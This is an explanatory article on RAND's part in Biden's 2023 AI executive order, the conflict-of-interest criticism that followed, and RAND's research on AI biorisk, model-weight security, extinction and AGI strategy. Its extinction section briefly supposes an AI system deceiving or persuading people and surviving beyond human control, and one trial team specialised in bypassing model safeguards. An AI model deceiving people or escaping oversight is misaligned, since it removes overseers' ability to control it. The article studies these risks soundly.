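Politico reported in October that Open Philanthropy helped fund a network of AI advisers in Washington, and that Jeff Alstott, who led RAND's AI center, had drafted a proposal for licensing advanced AI. In December Politico reported that Matheny had told a RAND staff meeting, a few days before Biden signed the executive order, that RAND had helped the White House with it. Politico had a recording of the meeting. It also reported that some staff were uneasy about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism.

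Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used this reporting in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to his summary of Politico, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security. An AI researcher quoted in Politico, and later by Liberty Nation, thought that helping an administration carry out its own priorities was technical assistance, but that being the "initial recommender for key provisions" made RAND an "influence operation".

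RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, acknowledged that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions of the order, according to Cruz's letter. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that Hiday described the work as part of RAND's normal job of doing research and sharing it. Nevo thought Politico's article had a "conspiratorial tone" and said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He said the Meselson Center had no direct part in the order and had not known about it, though the center's work might have indirectly influenced the order's non-security parts.

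In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in the order. This is at best a narrow description, and it fits Politico's account only if it means that he did not work on the text himself. Alstott could have supplied drafts without him, and Matheny could have been telling staff about other people's work. But Matheny had publicly proposed several of the same measures, he led the organization that helped with the order, and he discussed that help at the meeting.

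The donations and the executive order are also connected in a way neither side has stressed. Open Philanthropy's gifts gave RAND more of the freedom Matheny wanted to study questions that sponsors hadn't set. A think tank with such money is more likely to bring proposals to the government before anyone asks. The researcher in Politico objected to this practice, which RAND would call independence.

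### How closely the order followed RAND's proposals

Cruz's most testable claim is that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's Senate testimony of 19 September 2023. His letter cites both in one footnote but does not match each recommendation to a provision. Section 4 of the order covered the same three stages as the testimony (hardware, training and release), but it was weaker than RAND's proposals in several places.

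| Subject | What RAND's leaders proposed in 2023 | What section 4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips | Companies report clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second |
| Training | Companies report runs above 10^26 operations | The same threshold, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Cloud customers | Cloud companies with defense contracts check who their customers are | The Commerce Department proposes rules on reporting foreign customers who train large models |
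| Theft of model weights | Defense contracts require strong cybersecurity | Companies report how they protect the weights |
| Release | Companies run safety evaluations and red-team tests first | Companies report red-team results, but need no approval |
| Licensing | Matheny supported it in answer to senators; Alstott drafted a proposal | Nothing |

The most striking match is the training threshold, which was the same number Matheny had given the House science committee in June. The order also used the Defense Production Act to require reports, as he had suggested in April. Its threshold for clusters, however, was much higher than his. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations per second, so the order's threshold corresponded to roughly 100,000 such chips, a hundred times Matheny's figure. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold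 in 10^6 seconds, or less than 12 days.

Cruz was broadly right about the subjects the order covered, but he overstated how much of RAND's program it adopted, since it required reports rather than licenses. The overlap may also have had other sources. Nevo pointed out that companies had promised to protect model weights in voluntary commitments to the White House months before RAND published its report on the subject. But the drafts Politico described make it hard to believe that RAND had only a minor influence on section 4.

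Cruz also described the order as letting officials monitor "all companies" developing or considering an AI model. The order's reporting thresholds excluded nearly all of them, and no model then on the market was publicly known to have reached 10^26 operations. This weakens his argument that the order protected established companies, since the largest developers would have had to report first and small rivals would have had nothing to report. His objection would apply better to licensing, because the cost of getting permission could keep new companies out.

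Cruz also linked the order to censorship. The order required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". Its definition of these models covered help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and escape from human control, and did not mention false information. But another part of section 4 dealt with labeling AI-generated content. He could also cite an April 2024 RAND paper that suggested requirements for "basic content moderation regimes" on AI platforms, and two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation. The paper and contracts show that RAND studied and advised on online speech, but not that its advice on dangerous models was a cover for controlling that speech.

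The same RAND paper warned that a new president could overturn the order, and advised Congress to consider more lasting laws. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made companies report every quarter, but had not finished it. The federal reporting requirement, the provision at the center of the dispute, lapsed with the order after less than 15 months.

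### Anthropic's trust

In his letter, Cruz also raised Matheny's link to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number they can choose grows over time to a majority of the board. Anthropic named Matheny a trustee in September 2023, the month before Biden signed the order.

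Matheny had a clear conflict, because he was a trustee of Anthropic while running an organization that was helping the White House write rules for Anthropic and its competitors. RAND reviewed the position for conflicts of interest, and Matheny held no stake in the company, so he would not have profited from rules that helped it. His loyalties were still divided, because a trustee is supposed to care about how the company does. The order's reporting requirement gave Anthropic no obvious advantage, since it applied equally to its rivals.

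Matheny left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he stepped down to prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and VentureBeat reported that month that his term would end on 31 December. More than eight months later, Cruz still described him in a letter as "one of five members", relying on Anthropic's announcement from September 2023. That was out of date, but Matheny had been a trustee while RAND worked on the order. His departure also suggests that someone at RAND or Anthropic, possibly Matheny himself, thought the critics had a reasonable concern.

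Some of Cruz's other evidence about company ties was weaker. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook. Moskovitz was, however, an early investor in Anthropic, and VentureBeat noted that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once sat on OpenAI's board. Cruz also cited Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023. She is a poor example of RAND serving the company's interests, because she had just voted to dismiss its chief executive.

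### Other complaints about grants and hiring

In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. Politico reported that RAND was expected to receive a grant. The members asked how the agency would choose recipients and worried that much AI safety research had not gone through proper scientific review. Their complaint was about the quality of research rather than donors, and RAND could answer it only by publishing work that other experts could check.

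In 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* returned to Matheny's time in the White House, examining the hiring of Benjamin Buchanan, his former colleague at CSET, and the links both men had to that center while in government. Cruz had complained in 2024 about a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, because he thought such staff might serve their organizations' funders. The Examiner cautioned that ties to CSET do not prove the center or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. The case concerns the same network as the criticism of RAND, but it is not evidence about RAND's research.

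### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute is partly about whether RAND advised the government or lobbied it. RAND says it does "not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes". That is hard to reconcile with testimony asking for particular reporting thresholds, or with a draft licensing proposal. Under American tax rules for charities, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, so drafting text for an executive order does not count. But RAND's leaders plainly argued for policies they favored, which is lobbying in the everyday sense. They did much of this in public hearings, where anyone could object, but the drafts for the White House were not public at the time.

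It is harder to establish whether money shaped RAND's conclusions. Matheny had worried about human extinction since at least 2007, long before Open Philanthropy gave RAND anything, so the gifts did not create his views, but they did help him hire staff and choose subjects. The critics' evidence does not show that a donor changed any finding, and RAND has published studies whose results do not favor alarm. Bias in the choice of questions would be less visible, because a center can report every result honestly and still study one kind of danger and neglect another.

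Raji and Venkatasubramanian's objection would still apply if RAND's donors had no stake in the outcome. Policymakers have limited time, and discriminatory hiring systems and false arrests harm people today, while an AI-assisted pandemic may never happen. Matheny answers that some disasters are too large to wait for, and that governments can take useful precautions without an exact forecast. The two concerns do not always compete, since the 2023 executive order also had sections on civil rights, workers and privacy. They compete more directly for researchers and grants, where the case for RAND's priorities depends on whether AI makes such disasters more likely.

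## What RAND's research on AI risk found

RAND's researchers have tested parts of Matheny's case more thoroughly than others. They ran experiments on biological weapons, relied mostly on expert judgment about the theft of model weights, and used scenarios and history to study extinction and war. Some of their results support his concern and others weaken it.

### Planning an attack with and without a language model

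On 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the executive order, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest released an interim report. They wrote that language models had not produced explicit instructions for making a biological weapon, but could offer guidance that might help someone plan an attack. They did not yet know whether the guidance was better than what a search engine could find.

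The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, came out in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tried to measure uplift, the extra ability an AI model gives someone beyond what other available tools provide. They formed 15 teams of three researchers, who played attackers such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. The main comparison used 12 of the teams. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others had the internet and one of two unnamed language models. The teams did no laboratory work, and each had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

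Four experts in biology and four in security graded each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and graded it again. The researchers combined the two kinds of grade into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan with grades of 4 and 9 therefore scores 6, whereas an ordinary average would give it 6.5. The formula penalises uneven grades because an attack needs both parts to work.

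Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 averaged by teams with only the internet. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023.

The trial was too small to exclude a moderate effect. Its published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval ranging from the model lowering scores by about 1.2 points to raising them by 0.8. The researchers estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm one of 0.22. No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" grade, so the trial also provides little evidence on whether a model could help someone who was already close to a workable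 plan.

Safeguards affected the result too. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The researchers did not test models without safeguards or models retrained for the purpose.

The results of the three remaining teams suggest that people's skills mattered more than their access to a model. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI had access to models but produced the worst and third-worst plans. A team expert at bypassing safeguards scored highest, at 5.24, but mainly because its members read the academic literature carefully. Only four experts graded that plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

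RAND's study weakens the case for alarm about the chatbots of 2023. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the early experiments and noted that OpenAI also found no significant effect when it tested 100 people. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail to judge whether it was significant. All three studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they were not fully independent.

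Mouton and colleagues also noted that biological terrorism has been rare. Of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years, only 36 involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. This record suggests that successful biological attacks are difficult, but it is weak evidence about what people could do with much better tools.

### The case that newer models raise the risk

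RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) made a more alarming argument about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists pick up at the bench and find hard to put into words. It argued that much of this skill can be broken down into separate abilities, and that a model can explain many of them in words. The paper was disputing the view that would-be attackers lack essential tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't supply.

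Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned from material online. The University of Virginia blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that his notes recorded repeated troubleshooting as well as recipes. Brent and McKelvey judged his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses.

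Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By their assessment, all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, the achievement that had first drawn Matheny to the subject. They concluded that companies' safety assessments were underestimating the danger. In a June 2025 draft, they suggested that it might already be too late for better tests to make much difference.

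Their evidence shows that models can give good advice, but it does not show uplift, because they had no comparison group using only the internet and did not test whether a novice could follow the advice in a laboratory. Breivik is also an awkward example because he worked with explosives and succeeded without a language model, which suggests that determined people could already learn a great deal from the web. His case is also only one success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money, but failed to make a biological weapon work because it did not understand the bacterium it was using.

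Peppin and colleagues made a broader objection to this kind of research, though not in reply to Brent and McKelvey. They argued that getting information is only an early step toward an attack, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and must then release the agent successfully. They found no published experiments that connected better information to success at those later steps.

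*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a study done outside RAND, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with language models or with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how many finished the whole sequence, though the people with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The experiment tests the tacit-knowledge argument better than conversations with a chatbot do. It suggests that tacit knowledge was still a substantial barrier in mid-2025, but doesn't settle whether the models helped a little.

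According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts, but its real-world effect remained unclear, partly because much of the evidence is confidential and laws often prohibit the most relevant tests.

### Specialised biology tools

Like chatbots, AI models trained on biological data pose risks. Scientists use them for tasks such as designing proteins, but some could help a skilled attacker make something more dangerous than what exists in nature. In 2025 RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The researchers surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 state-of-the-art ones in detail, considering what each tool could do, how someone might misuse it, how mature it was and how easily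 people could get it.

According to RAND, the index rated 13 biological AI tools red, meaning a high priority for safeguards, and 15 amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. Many of the most worrying tools were fully open source. The index supports concern about a small group of tools, roughly 1% of those surveyed, but not about biological AI in general. It ranks potential for misuse and does not measure how much any tool would help an attacker in practice.

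These biological tools usually need an expert to run them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take the expert's place in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* An agent is a language model that can use software and carry out a series of steps by itself. The researchers asked agents built on seven frontier models which tool suits a given job, then had them operate two tools on simple tasks.

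Many of the models scored around 80% when a question simply described a function, but all of them did worse when they had to work out which tool a realistic project needed. The agents could often operate the tools, but most could not do so consistently, and they frequently failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to steer them. The most advanced closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, often refused risky requests or had them blocked by a filter.

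The study moderately supports the case for concern. It shows that agents can already do some work that used to require training, but Lee and colleagues tested only the early stages of using a tool and did not compare novices with and without agents. Safeguards on closed models also don't restrain someone who uses a capable open model.

### The evidence from 2026

Older tests had become too easy to track progress by August 2026. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analysed models' test results with item response theory, a statistical method that people also use to design exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

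P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ is far above b for every model, all of them get the question right and it no longer reveals anything. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology questions had reached this point. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. A high score on those tasks is a warning sign, although their connection to actual attacks is still theoretical.

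In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, who runs CAST, said that models could now work with remotely operated laboratories, without human involvement, to design and make "a variety of potentially concerning products". Nevo also said that RAND's evaluations showed models getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own. These claims are much stronger than anything in the 2024 trial, but Nevo made them in an interview and gave no figures.

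In August 2026 RAND proposed nine safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks, including early detection of misuse and controls on access to dangerous information and materials. The lead author, Steph Guerra, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". RAND's other research is consistent with that assessment. It gives better grounds for concern in 2026 than in 2024 because AI models improved, but RAND has not published a controlled trial showing that the models make a successful attack substantially more likely.

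### Protecting model weights

Matheny told senators in 2023 that theft was one of the most likely ways for an attacker to get a powerful model. In May 2024 Nevo and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's main study of the problem. They reviewed past attacks and security research, and interviewed experts from AI companies, cybersecurity and national security agencies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five kinds of attacker. They also defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop one kind of attacker and all the weaker ones.

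| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

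Nevo and colleagues recommended that companies keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, set up programs against insider threats and hire outsiders to test their defenses. Companies could do much of this fairly soon, but SL5 would need new hardware and isolated networks that could take years to develop, so the researchers wanted that work to begin early.

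The study supports Matheny's worry that companies could not yet keep out the strongest attackers. It does not estimate how likely a theft is, and its feasibility ratings are expert judgments because companies and governments rarely publish details of successful attacks. No security level can protect a model once its developer has released the weights publicly.

Companies have adopted the levels as a common vocabulary. Google DeepMind used them in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* to recommend how tightly to protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. RAND says its work set a standard that many frontier laboratories now use, but does not name the laboratories. A company that uses the levels to set a target may not have reached it. RAND has since advised the US government and AI companies on building data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

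### Could AI cause extinction?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three ways an AI system might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate. For each, they asked what the system would have to do and what physical limits or human responses might stop it.

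RAND researchers found that it would be immensely difficult for AI to cause human extinction by any of the routes they studied, but they could not rule it out. Nuclear war seemed the least likely to succeed, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. Pathogens were a more plausible threat, though even a disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. An AI system would also need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, deceive or persuade people to help, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

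This finding weakens the case for treating extinction as an imminent danger. It also suggests that governments could watch for warning signs, since an AI system would need to acquire these abilities and would probably take a long time to carry out its plan. The paper gives no probability, so its result can't be used in the kind of calculation Matheny made in 2007. The researchers could also test only the routes they were able to describe, and a system much more capable than people might find another.

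They set a very high standard for extinction. A disaster that killed several billion people would not count, though it would be the worst event in history. Matheny had made the same distinction in 2007. A government would still want to prevent both outcomes. Vermeer later argued in *Scientific American* for precautions that would help whether or not AI caused the disaster, such as reducing nuclear arsenals and improving disease surveillance.

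### General intelligence, war and superintelligence

RAND's work on AGI is mostly about strategy. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd argued that AGI could:

- give one country a sudden and decisive military advantage;
- gradually change the balance of power by transforming economies and societies;
- help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction;
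- act on its own in ways that people can't control;
- make the world less stable, even if no one succeeds in building it.

The list helps officials avoid preparing for only one of these dangers. Steps against one danger can make another worse, as when a country races for a military advantage and frightens its rivals. Mitre and Predd did not estimate how likely each danger was. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold for AGI as possibly unknowable and predicts that AI will transform economies and armed forces whether or not anyone crosses it.

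Zachary Burdette and three RAND colleagues were more reassuring about war. In a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they considered six ways AI might start a major conflict. It could shift the balance of power, tempt a country to attack before a rival grew stronger, make aggression easier, or cause domestic unrest that leaders tried to deflect by starting a conflict abroad. Military AI could also act by accident or give leaders bad advice. The four concluded that none of these was likely to trigger a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence and leaders' usual caution in a crisis would still restrain countries.

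That weakens one part of the case for alarm, but the argument is based on history rather than a test. It is most convincing where people still make the decisions, and less reassuring about accidents, given the unintended escalation in RAND's 2020 war game.

By 2026, several RAND researchers were arguing against treating AI as a simple race. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommended that the United States concentrate on the long-term effort of spreading AI through its economy rather than on reaching AGI quickly. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argued that people would need to find a way to live alongside AI while keeping real control over their lives, and would need enough international stability to do so. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026)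 proposed that the United States focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open during the race, rather than on winning or slowing it.

RAND applied a similar idea to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in a paper of 15 September 2026. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists it as *Artificial Superintelligence*. The authors identified five questions that nobody can yet answer:

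- How soon will AI become too dangerous to be worth its benefits?
- Can people and superintelligent systems coexist?
- Can countries agree to restrain development?
- Could one country gain a decisive and lasting lead?
- Could a government stop other programs by force or technology controls?

Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 473* that different answers favor very different strategies. The paper compares seven, ranging from letting markets drive development as fast as possible, through American dominance or joint development with China, to a verified global halt. The most pessimistic strategy is to build self-sufficient settlements so that some people survive if everything else fails. Since the United States can't tell which strategy will be right, the paper recommends preparing for several at once by investing in safety research, ways to monitor computing power, methods for verifying international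 agreements and emergency plans.

This is the approach to deep uncertainty that Matheny had described in 2023. It is sensible for investments that help under several strategies, such as better monitoring. It works less well when strategies conflict. A government can't both halt frontier development and push ahead to dominate it, and waiting may rule one of them out. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the paper and thought current American policy focused almost entirely on speed. The paper treats human extinction as a serious possibility but offers no new evidence that it is likely.

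### Findings and funders

Several of these publications reached conclusions that would be hard to explain if donors were paying for alarming ones. In January 2024, a month after Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's gifts, RAND published a trial that found no significant uplift. Its researchers later judged extinction extremely hard to bring about and a major war caused by AI unlikely. Lee and colleagues, who listed Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) and Jaan Tallinn among their donors, reported that the agents were unreliable. They wrote that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

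These results count against the charge, but less strongly than they might seem to. A funder worried about pandemics also benefits from learning that a threat is smaller than it feared, because it can spend its money elsewhere. A reassuring result about current models also leaves a reason to test the next ones, as Mouton and colleagues recommended. None of these studies gave a donor grounds to stop supporting the field.

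It is more plausible that donors influence which questions are studied. RAND says that much of CAST's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors", so in many cases no government client has asked for it. The center's subjects include AI-assisted biology, the security of AI systems, computing power and defenses against pandemics, but not the present harms that some of RAND's critics wanted policymakers to put first. Other parts of RAND may cover those harms. In RAND's *Canary*, Matheny says that RAND studies the effects of AI "across nearly every policy domain".

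Vermeer and his co-authors doubted that AI could easily cause extinction, but a donor's priorities could still have influenced their choice to study the question. To find out, an outsider would need to know which other projects RAND's researchers proposed and which of them its leaders declined to fund.
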